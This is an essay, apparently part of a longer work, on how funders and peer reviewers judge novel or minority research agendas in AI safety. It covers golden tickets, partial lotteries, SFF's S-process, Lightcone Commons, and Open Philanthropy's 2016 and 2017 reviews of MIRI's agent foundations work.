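A panel with no ties to any company can still deny funding to an unusual agenda because its members score unfamiliar work lower. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an older finding that scientists drop between a third and a half of the projects that reviewers reject.

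### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues tested reviewers in a real competition at an American medical school, for research on hormone-related disease. Scientists sent in 150 short proposals, each with a single author. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, including many who had never published on the disease, and gave each 15 proposals at random. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, producing 2,130 scores in total. They didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

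Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had not appeared together in any of about 21 million earlier articles. The keywords were those librarians use to index medical papers. After adjusting for topic, the author's record and features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6).

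The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the more conventional ones, slightly more novelty raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017) describes a similar pattern in panels that choose research and development projects, which reward some novelty but penalize too much.

Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own. The most distant reviewers scored a proposal about one point higher than the closest ones did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this difference is good evidence that closeness lowers scores. Boudreau and colleagues think this happens because experts notice more flaws. Ranking the 150 proposals using only the closest experts' scores moved the average proposal by 32 places.

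The result on novelty is less secure, since nobody can assign novelty at random. The adjusted estimate uses only 689 of the scores, all for proposals from the school's own staff, and without adjustments the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could be chance. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. But even if the reviewers were right about each proposal, funding only the highest-scoring ones could leave a field with too little variety, for the reasons Kitcher gave.

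Two common remedies, hiding authors' names and adding reviewers, don't help much against a bias against novelty. Reviewers penalised novelty although they didn't know the authors' names, and adding more reviewers doesn't cancel an error that most of them share.

### Why funding may make science conservative

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science* (2019) that three changes over two centuries each gave scientists less freedom, and less reason, to challenge fundamental theories. When science became a profession, researchers' careers began to depend on the approval of other researchers. After the Second World War, governments paid for much of science through proposals that peers judged before the work began. Then projects became larger and more expensive, which made it harder to take a risk on an unusual idea.

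Adrian Currie raises a similar worry about research on existential risk in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019). Risks from new technologies have few precedents, cut across disciplines and lack settled methods of study, so he thinks the field needs people who will try unfamiliar approaches. But ordinary scientific careers reward dependable results. Currie calls a science well-adapted when its incentives suit the problem it faces, so cautious reviewers may suit a mature field very well.

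If Currie is right, no single way of choosing projects will suit all of AI safety. A cautious panel could probably compare two proposals for testing models' knowledge of biology fairly well. It would be much worse at comparing either with a proposal to define what a goal is.

AI safety also differs from the sciences Stanford describes because private donors pay for much of it, and some of them like to fund long shots. These donors can protect unusual work or shut it out, depending on how they combine their advisers' opinions.

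### Three recommenders and $9 million

Suppose a donor has $9 million, three advisers (called recommenders) and three agendas to choose from. The scores are invented.

| Recommender | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

If the donor funds the two agendas with the best averages, A and B get $4.5 million each and C gets nothing, although C received the highest single score. If the donor instead gives each recommender $3 million to give to their first choice, A gets $6 million and C gets $3 million.

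The second rule, a protected minority voice, lets a minority of judges fund a project or put their dissent on record. Its supporters tend to overlook a drawback. Project B now gets nothing, because two people rather like it but nobody likes it best.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund one proposal even if the other reviewers disagree. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. Applicants submit short descriptions of risky projects, and reviewers score them without knowing who wrote them. Each reviewer also gets one golden ticket. In the example, the third recommender would use a ticket on C.

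Because each reviewer has only one ticket, it costs something to use. A reviewer who spends it on a friend's weak proposal can't use it on a brilliant one. But the ticket helps an agenda only if a sympathetic reviewer reads the proposal and likes it better than everything else in the pile. (Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI, which owed a lot to one enthusiastic outside reviewer, came about in a somewhat similar way.)

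The Danish programme shows that a foundation can run such a rule for years, but there is little evidence on whether ticketed projects do better than the ones they displace. To find out, a funder would have to give tickets to some randomly chosen panels and not to others, then follow the projects both groups fund.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals they consider too weak, and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany began trying this in 2017 in *Experiment!*, its programme for daring research. A jury picked its favourites, and the foundation drew further winners from the other proposals the jury thought good enough. The British Academy has used a draw for its small research grants, worth up to £10,000, since 2022.

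The Academy reported that applications and awards afterwards came from a wider range of universities and ethnic backgrounds. That is encouraging if reviewers had been favouring familiar names, but it doesn't show whether the winners' research was more unusual or any better.

In *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019), Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk makes a theoretical case for allocating some research funding by lottery. He simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which higher ground stands for more significant research. A review panel can judge only projects close to what has already been explored, so it keeps funding familiar approaches, while a lottery also funds unfamiliar ones. On large landscapes, funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review, but the advantage depended on the landscape's size. People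 who think AI safety still lacks its important ideas will see the field as a large landscape, and those who think current training methods need only refinement will see it as a small one, so the camps would probably disagree about the lottery too.

New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its exploratory grants. Liu and colleagues surveyed the council's applicants (*The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, 2020), and of the 126 who answered, 63% supported this and 25% opposed it. Support was lower, at 40%, for using a lottery for other kinds of grant.

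A lottery protects a minority agenda less than it seems to, because a proposal must first qualify for the draw. For an agenda that most reviewers think is misguided, the entry rule matters more than the draw. With a minimum average score of 5, C would not qualify. If proposals instead needed a score of 8 from at least one reviewer, A and C would qualify and B would not.

### Long grants to people

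A funder can also choose a researcher and let them choose the project. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the best-known example in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction. The NIH mostly paid for a specified project for a shorter time.

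The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with similarly accomplished scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but were funded by NIH grants. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso estimated that the HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. The HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often.

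HHMI looks for people about to do something remarkable, so some of the difference may come from selection that the matching didn't capture. It also gives generous budgets, so the study can't isolate the effect of the long horizon.

Some AI safety donors already fund individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor. This kind of support suits an agenda whose next step nobody can specify, which is common in agent foundations. It does little for a newcomer with an odd idea and no track record, who may do better with a regrantor.

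### Regranting

A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and can make grants from it within days, without anyone else's approval. Timaeus got its first funding from four regrantors.

SFF has a version of this called speculation grants. Jaan Tallinn or an adviser chooses trusted people who can fund an applicant early, and the fund later counts that money towards whatever its main process recommends. These early grantors sometimes back work that the later judges value less. In 2025 they gave some applicants a total of $590,000 more than the main process recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for instance, got $235,000 early and a final recommendation of only $85,000.

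Speculation grants also largely determine which applications get evaluated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. A recommender can directly add an application that no early grantor backed, but the fund says this is rare.

Lightcone Commons, a donor platform launched in 2026, offers a similar scheme. When a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next full round also supports that project, the first $10,000 from the round refills the regrantor's budget. This makes it safe to fund promising groups early. But it also rewards regrantors for guessing what later judges will like, and a regrantor who keeps backing work that everyone else rejects will run out of money unless a donor tops up the budget.

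### A reserved share

A funder can set money aside for work that its usual judges tend to pass over. The 2025 round of SFF had a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks with three each. The Fairness Track was closest to research on present social harms. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million, and its recommenders included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who have written about bridging the gap between AI safety and AI ethics.

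The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track gave $1.8 million, less than its planned minimum. The fund's Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, had the same planned range and gave $14 million. A planned budget evidently doesn't guarantee that a track will give that much. The fund said recommenders ranged so widely across applications that the division into tracks lost much of its meaning, but it didn't explain the Fairness Track's shortfall in its announcement.

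The Fairness Track still made a difference to particular groups. Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University received $170,000, all of it from the track's recommenders, and a single panel of AI safety specialists might well have given it nothing.

For 2026 the fund added three separate rounds of $2–4 million, each with its own recommenders, for work that earlier rounds may not have supported. The rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so they widen the range of causes but do little for neglected agendas in AI safety. A funder could run the same kind of round for agent foundations.

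### How the S-process works

The S-process, which produced these figures, combines several of the devices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022) describes the aim as favouring projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than projects that every recommender is excited to fund. A round has five main steps:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they want to support, showing how much good a further dollar would do. In earlier versions of the software they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and the shape of the line between the two.
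2. The software shows where recommenders disagree most. They discuss those cases and revise their curves.
3. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value letting each one direct a further dollar. This settles the recommenders' budgets.
4. The algorithm simulates the recommenders taking turns. In the round of late 2021, each gave $1,000 at a time to whichever applicant they thought would benefit most, given what it had already received.
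5. The donor looks at the result, may adjust it, and pays.

The curves change the outcome of the $9 million example. Suppose each score is the value of an agenda's first dollar, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $6 million. The third recommender still gives everything to C. The second starts with A, but switches to B once A has $750,000, since the first recommender is still paying for A.

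| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund the two best averages | $4.5M | $4.5M | $0 |
| Each recommender funds a first choice | $6.0M | $0 | $3.0M |
| Recommenders take turns, with falling value | $3.4M | $2.6M | $3.0M |
| One average recommender, with falling value | $3.5M | $3.1M | $2.4M |

All three agendas get funding when the recommenders take turns. As the last row shows, C still gets $2.4 million if the donor instead averages the three recommenders' curves and spends all $9 million accordingly. In this example, most of C's protection comes from recognizing that A's sixth million does less good than its first, rather than from having a champion.

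Champions matter more when money is short. If there is only $3 million in total, the average recommender gives C nothing, but recommenders who take turns allocating $1 million each still give it $1 million.

Something like this comparison happened in 2025, when SFF included a simulated recommender, as it had in 2024. This Synthetic Mean Recommender used the average of all the real recommenders' curves. Of the 88 projects on the published list, 57 got nothing from it. One of them, MIRI, got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 total from the Freedom Track.

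MIRI's case supports only limited conclusions. The simulated recommender directed only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million, and the value it placed on further funding for MIRI presumably fell once the Freedom Track had given so much. Two of the six main recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. In an earlier round, at least, the rules stopped people from funding a group with which they had a conflict of interest, so these likely supporters probably couldn't fund MIRI. And $1,392,000 of the total was a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors give, so one track's support wasn't enough to secure that money.

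The process tends to favour applicants with large ambitions over a theorist who wants two salaries. If the curve is a straight line, further funding for an applicant who claims to be able to use $1 million still looks half as valuable after the first $500,000, while further funding for one who honestly asked for $500,000 looks worthless. Recommenders can correct for this.

SFF also changes its recommenders from round to round, so an agenda can lose its champions. If one in five of the people SFF might invite would champion a certain agenda, six recommenders picked at random would include no champion about 26% of the time, and twelve would include none about 7% of the time. A group that depends on one-year grants could therefore lose its funding by chance, which is a good reason to combine this process with longer grants.

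### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) opened the same basic method to many donors. Recommenders, whom the platform calls evaluators, rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors rank the evaluators and may also pick projects themselves. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants it to have $100,000 and the other $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

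Nobody can block anyone else's grant. This rule protects minority agendas, but the unilateralist's curse implies that it also protects harmful projects. Evaluators needn't look at every application or attend meetings, so someone who knows one neglected area can review only that area. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due by 22 October 2026 and a new round every three months.

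A camp's protection on Lightcone Commons depends on finding a donor who trusts one of its members. Mowshowitz, one of the platform's evaluators, calls it neutral in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, but neutral rules don't make evaluators neutral. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a grantmaker recruited by a private donor objects to academics who reject or haven't considered the arguments about misaligned superintelligence, on the grounds that they aren't working on the main obstacles to survival. An advocate should have strong views, but researchers who study present social harms will need an advocate of their own.

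Evaluators also earn 2% of the money they direct, or $60,000 on $3 million. This pays them for careful work they might otherwise skip, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like.

### What real dissent does for a group

A minority camp can have funding and still be ignored. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth spent decades studying how dissent affects groups, and her results suggest that the majority has the most to gain from listening to dissenters.

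Nemeth and Julianne Kwan (1987) showed people strings of letters and asked which three-letter word they noticed first. Most people saw a word that read forwards. The experimenters then told some participants that most of their group had first noticed a word that read backwards, and told others that only one person had. When participants later had to find as many words as they could, those who had heard about a majority tended to copy it and read backwards, while those who had heard about a lone dissenter read in both directions and found more words. The dissenter made them look at the letters in more ways without persuading them of anything.

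Organisations often try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority on request. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared devil's advocates with real dissenters in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who believed the position they were arguing. In related work, people who heard a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already held.

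The experiments used short tasks among strangers, whereas AI safety researchers have had some of their arguments for fifteen years. A real dissenter whom everyone has stopped listening to may do less good than one in an experiment. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that an AI company can test its research strategy by asking a few employees to attack it. The company would probably learn more by hiring someone from a rival camp.

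### Recording dissent in joint reports

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing the field has to a joint statement. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report mostly records disagreement in the text itself, such as experts' widely differing views on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

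That is honest and easy to read, but a policymaker can't learn from it which experts hold which view, how many there are, or what would change their minds. The 2024 interim edition went a little further by including a short section of differing views, in which a panel member worried that the report's language could make humanity's prospects seem bleak no matter what anyone did.

Other expert bodies let dissenters publish their own arguments. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended preventive services for women that health insurers should cover. One of its 16 members, the economist Anthony Lo Sasso, thought the committee had worked too fast and mixed its preferences with its evidence. The report printed his dissent under his name, followed by the other members' reply. Readers could compare the arguments and see how much support each one had.

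American intelligence agencies also record dissent, but it can get lost when a report is prepared for the public. In October 2002 a joint estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected in the same document that the evidence was inadequate, and inspectors later found no revived programme. The public version mentioned only that some unnamed specialists disagreed about the purpose of certain aluminium tubes, so a politician who read that would have had little idea that a whole agency rejected the main conclusion.

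Phrases such as "some experts" carry the same risk in a report on AI. A named dissent of a page or two, with a reply and a mention in the summary, would be an easy improvement, but it might give a fringe view more prominence than it deserves, as Biddle and Leuschner would warn. Limiting dissents to panel members and printing how many signed each one would reduce that danger.

### When protection should end

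All these methods can also sustain a bad agenda. Most unpopular proposals are unpopular for good reasons, and a champion may support one out of loyalty to old friends. A camp with a secure income also has less need to answer its critics.

Funders can sustain a minority agenda by keeping protected grants small relative to the whole budget and by deciding, before support begins, when it will end. In the period that Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied, HHMI reviewed its scientists after five years, and those it dropped kept some funding for two more years while they looked for other support. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* (2023) shows a similar practice in AI safety. Of the $2.96 million it gave over two years, $370,000 was an "exit grant" for work the funder didn't intend to keep supporting.

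Funders shouldn't review a minority agenda too soon. Nesvisky (2016) reports a study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan in which highly novel papers had less impact than others at first and more later. A funder who counted citations after two or three years would tend to cancel the wrong projects.

Feyerabend's complaint about time limits applies here, because a supporter can always ask for another year. Written conditions make it harder to grant that request out of habit. An interpretability group could name the predictions about ordinary models that it expects to get right by the review date. An agent foundations group might have to show that outside researchers had used one of its definitions or proofs. If a group missed its target, its supporter could still argue for an extension, but would have to explain what went wrong.

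When a protected agenda fails its review, a funder could stop paying for new staff but keep one or two researchers who know the work. Even a sceptic might accept the cost. Neural networks came back in the 1980s partly because a few people had kept working on them.

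## Can researchers from one camp judge the work of another?

A funder considering an unpopular research agenda has to find someone to judge it. People inside the camp may be lenient, and people outside may reject the assumptions that make the work seem worthwhile. Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2016 when deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and published an unusually detailed account of what it did.

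### The 2016 review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy four papers and one unpublished result, all from its agent foundations agenda. Most concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π but can't calculate a much later one should think it is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The remaining paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

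Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the papers, with two advisers on each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed the unpublished result, because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

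The advisers had their own views about what to study. MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant that all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work related to that paper. The paper proposed studying safety problems in machine learning systems, which was close to the opposite of MIRI's approach.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces the plan for the reviews. The outside experts were to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved understanding of their subject. The advisers had two further questions: how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda itself, and how much additional results of this kind would help with the danger from AI.

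Open Philanthropy also asked Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, to predict the verdicts. The table shows the probability he assigned to a "good" verdict for two of the papers.

| Question | Reviewers | *Inductive Coherence* | *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it good research by ordinary standards? | Outside experts | 20% | 10% |
| Does it advance MIRI's agenda? | Advisers | 45% | 50% |
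| Does it help with the danger from AI? | Advisers | 20% | 15% |

### Where the reviewers agreed and split

Overall, both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was the main exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it, although Soares had expected outsiders to like it less than most of the other papers. Opinions on one unfinished draft were very mixed. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought the papers together were roughly what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

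The outside experts were most useful when they checked the mathematics. One found gaps in the main proof of a paper on learning from delayed feedback, and suspected that repairing them would take MIRI considerable effort. Soares had said he would be surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer also overlooked part of the paper, asking why MIRI hadn't used a simpler standard method when, as Soares pointed out, the paper contained an example on which that method fails.

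The advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But some thought versions of the agenda could be valuable if pursued well. Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood the work better than the others did, or sympathised with it more. He had also collaborated with MIRI, which is one reason Open Philanthropy asked for recent papers by newer staff.

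One adviser's comments show how a reviewer's own agenda can affect a verdict. The adviser thought safety researchers should worry more about whether a particular system behaves reasonably and less about what an ideal reasoner would do with unlimited time. The adviser's example of good research was a correction to a popular learning algorithm that tended to be overoptimistic. Soares agreed that this was useful but expected machine learning researchers to do such work without MIRI. He wanted MIRI to work on problems that didn't suit those researchers.

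### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this because of the reviews and gave $500,000 for one year instead, despite "strong reservations" about the research.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own verdict on the group's research. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, so hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its work. If the reviewers were wrong, withholding money would do more harm to MIRI than to other groups, because MIRI was less likely to get funding from traditional sources. Open Philanthropy also valued having some researchers who concentrated on how standard methods might fail. In Laudan's terms, it treated MIRI's approach as worth pursuing without accepting it.

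Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing about the problem of giving AI systems the right values since 2001, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. The grant is therefore not a measure of how much Open Philanthropy valued the research alone.

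### What Soares replied

Soares accepted many of the criticisms, including that neither of the two main papers on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. He was interested in how they fitted together. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two contradictory claims never add up to more than 1, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns, like those in the digits of π. The simplest methods for doing each were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to the unpublished result, which MIRI later released as *Logical Induction*. The outside experts had reviewed the papers separately and hadn't seen that result.

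Soares traced most of the disagreement about priorities to two premises. He thought it would be much harder to make a smarter-than-human system safe if nobody had a principled understanding of how it reasoned. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first. A reviewer who didn't share those premises could follow every proof and still see little reason to continue the research. The people who judged the agenda's relevance to safety mostly didn't share them.

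MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. But they weren't evidence for it either, and it is hard to hold a group to account if it can explain away any bad review.

Longer conversations hadn't solved the problem in Dewey's case, even though he had done related research and had worked with MIRI before. Soares later admitted that a draft Dewey wrote midway through the process had revealed many misunderstandings that neither of them had noticed. He blamed himself for not asking Dewey to explain the ideas back to him sooner. A sceptical reader of the exchange thought it more likely that the research just wasn't very good, since it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing. He bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of the research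 wouldn't be more favourable.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the part of the agenda that aims to give a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. He gave this work about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe systems if it matured and they did little else on alignment, and about a 10% chance after allowing for other research. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

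Dewey gave weight to how few AI researchers had come to strongly support the work. MIRI's unusual writing and distance from universities could explain some of that. But he doubted that these barriers explained all of it, because researchers had taken up other ideas that MIRI promoted, such as building systems that accept correction.

Dewey also supplied the best objection to this argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made significant progress in philosophical decision theory, although few professional philosophers supported that work either. He blamed their lack of support on social dynamics and poor communication. He was more willing to accept this explanation for philosophers because a few who had studied the work seriously had convinced him it was good, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers.

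Dewey wanted to support some of the work even at a 10% chance, partly because other funders would probably neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the agenda was useful and to give other researchers a chance to take it up. Soares called Dewey's summary of the case for the research decent, but stressed that basic understanding should help with many kinds of failure, including ones researchers could already foresee.

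### The 2017 grant and one reviewer's praise

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as before (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's research.

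The sceptical reader lost his bet. Open Philanthropy's other advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several others in the field. The reviewer had something like a golden ticket, although nobody had fixed its value beforehand.

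In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a philosopher of science objected that Open Philanthropy's explanation was much shorter than the one from 2016, when she had expected one at least as full. When she asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. She argued that a panel of experts should judge such proposals and the applicants' methods and publication records, and noted that no journal had published *Logical Induction*.

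She was right about the secrecy. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the reviewer had special insight or a special liking for the agenda, and nobody could answer reasons they hadn't seen, which fails Longino's conditions for effective criticism. Her remedy is less convincing, since the funder had already consulted something like a panel and it had mostly been unimpressed. A second panel chosen in the same way might have repeated the first one's verdict, right or wrong. (A shorter version of *Logical Induction* had also appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2017.)

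Relying on one enthusiast also has a statistical problem. If each expert has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about a weak piece of work, a funder who asks 13 of them has about a 75% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. The comparison with Open Philanthropy isn't exact, because its thirteenth reviewer read a stronger result than the first twelve did, but the number of people a funder asked is still worth publishing alongside the praise.

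### What became of the agenda

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million in 2019 and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it gave $7.7 million, more than its three earlier general grants combined. This money supported MIRI as a whole, so it doesn't show growing confidence in agent foundations.

In 2024, MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left, but groups such as Dovetail and Resolution, along with individual researchers, continued the work on a small scale.

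The advisers have been right about one important thing so far. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from deep learning, and guests at that year's summit gave a median date for AGI that falls within 20 years of the review. The advisers thought MIRI's work was least likely to help in this situation. But nobody has yet shown whether developers can make a much more capable system safe without the principled understanding that Soares wanted. If they can't, MIRI's agenda may have addressed a real need, but too late to help.

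### Do reviewers favour their own school?

For *New Light on Old Boys* (1991), the sociologists Travis and Collins observed committees that awarded British research grants. Critics of peer review had mostly worried that reviewers favoured people from their own institutions. Travis and Collins found that reviewers also sometimes favoured people from their own school of thought, a bias they called cognitive particularism. They expected it to matter most in interdisciplinary work, in controversies and at the frontiers of research, all of which describe AI safety.

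We can't measure the size of the bias by observing a committee, because the proposals it favours may be better. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney avoided this problem by sending 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal versions of a paper that described the same procedure but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results went against their theory, and they even rated the identical methods as worse.

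In *The Sociology of Scientific Validity* (2018), Teplitskiy and colleagues studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Reviewers' scores rose by about 0.11 on a four-point scale for each step closer they were to the authors in the co-authorship network. Distant reviewers gave higher scores than very distant ones, although neither group had much to gain by favouring the authors. The researchers therefore suspected that much of the difference came from disagreement between schools of thought.

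This seems to conflict with the medical school competition studied by Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. But the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. A reviewer can know a subject well and disagree with a proposal's approach to studying it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows this kind of disagreement with MIRI. Such a reviewer may be harsh because of her knowledge, her assumptions, or both.

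Excluding sympathetic reviewers could still be a mistake. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were more biased towards work related to their own, but they were also better at judging its quality. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. This is a reason to keep insiders on AI safety review panels and tell readers who they are.

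### Better review in 2026

Several researchers announced plans in 2026 for a journal called *Alignment*. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, want to start with conceptual and theoretical work, which machine learning conferences often handle poorly and experts rarely review on forums. The advisory board includes researchers from Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. When they announced the journal, they had funding for the first year and expected to open submissions in April at the earliest.

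The journal's plans partly address the shortage of willing and qualified reviewers. The editors expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review, with higher pay for faster and better work. Under one possible scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a public abstract. Payment can give reviewers the time that MIRI's reviewers lacked, though Dewey's experience suggests that even 100 hours may not be enough.

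The public abstract is a better answer to the secrecy of the 2017 grant. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write it, describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, and may sign it. The editors tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference. In one paper, Abram Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, examined when a particular theory of decision-making would recommend replacing itself. Daniel Herrmann, a reviewer, explained in his public abstract why the results could help people who work on that theory, but warned that they rest on strong assumptions and don't show that the theory is better than its rivals. A reader from another camp could learn from this abstract without having to trust either man.

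Readers will see such an abstract only if the journal accepts the paper, so when reviewers reject a paper because they dislike its premises, the public won't see their reasons. The editors also plan to let researchers volunteer to review papers that interest them. Volunteers will probably read more carefully than assigned reviewers, but many will come from the author's own camp, so the editors will need to recruit critics as well. The journal also may not cover the work that is hardest to judge, because its editors worry that publishing speculative philosophy could damage a new journal's reputation.

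They plan to use AI for narrower jobs. Language models will suggest reviewers from other fields, since an editor can quickly dismiss a poor suggestion. The models will also look for errors that an editor can check. Reviewers will see an AI-written report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion.

A large trial supports this division of labour. Organisers of the AAAI-26 conference gave all 22,977 submissions a labelled AI review. Survey respondents later rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest advantages in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, so they would have been more useful for checking MIRI's proofs than for deciding whether its agenda mattered.

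A code of epistemic norms for safety research, dated July 2026, addresses how researchers conduct themselves. Such codes can encourage people to treat a rival's argument fairly, and they require no editors or reviewers' fees. But a fair-minded reviewer may still lack the background to follow the work, and a code provides no funding for acquiring it.

### Three questions for a review across agendas

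The plan for the 2016 review separated the main questions fairly well. But people outside the agenda answered all of them, and the grant reflected both their answers and several unrelated considerations. A cross-agenda review could keep the questions separate to the end and choose different reviewers for each.

| Question | Who should answer | What they should look at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the work correct? | Specialists in the method, from any camp | Proofs, experiments and the authors' replies |
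| Does it advance its own agenda? | People who know the agenda, including a critic | Several pieces of work, compared with aims stated earlier |
| Does the agenda matter? | People from several camps | The premises, and the value of success if they hold |

Outsiders can often judge whether work is correct, because they don't need to share an agenda's aims to find a mistake in a proof. The authors should be able to reply before reviewers reach a verdict, since reviewers make mistakes too.

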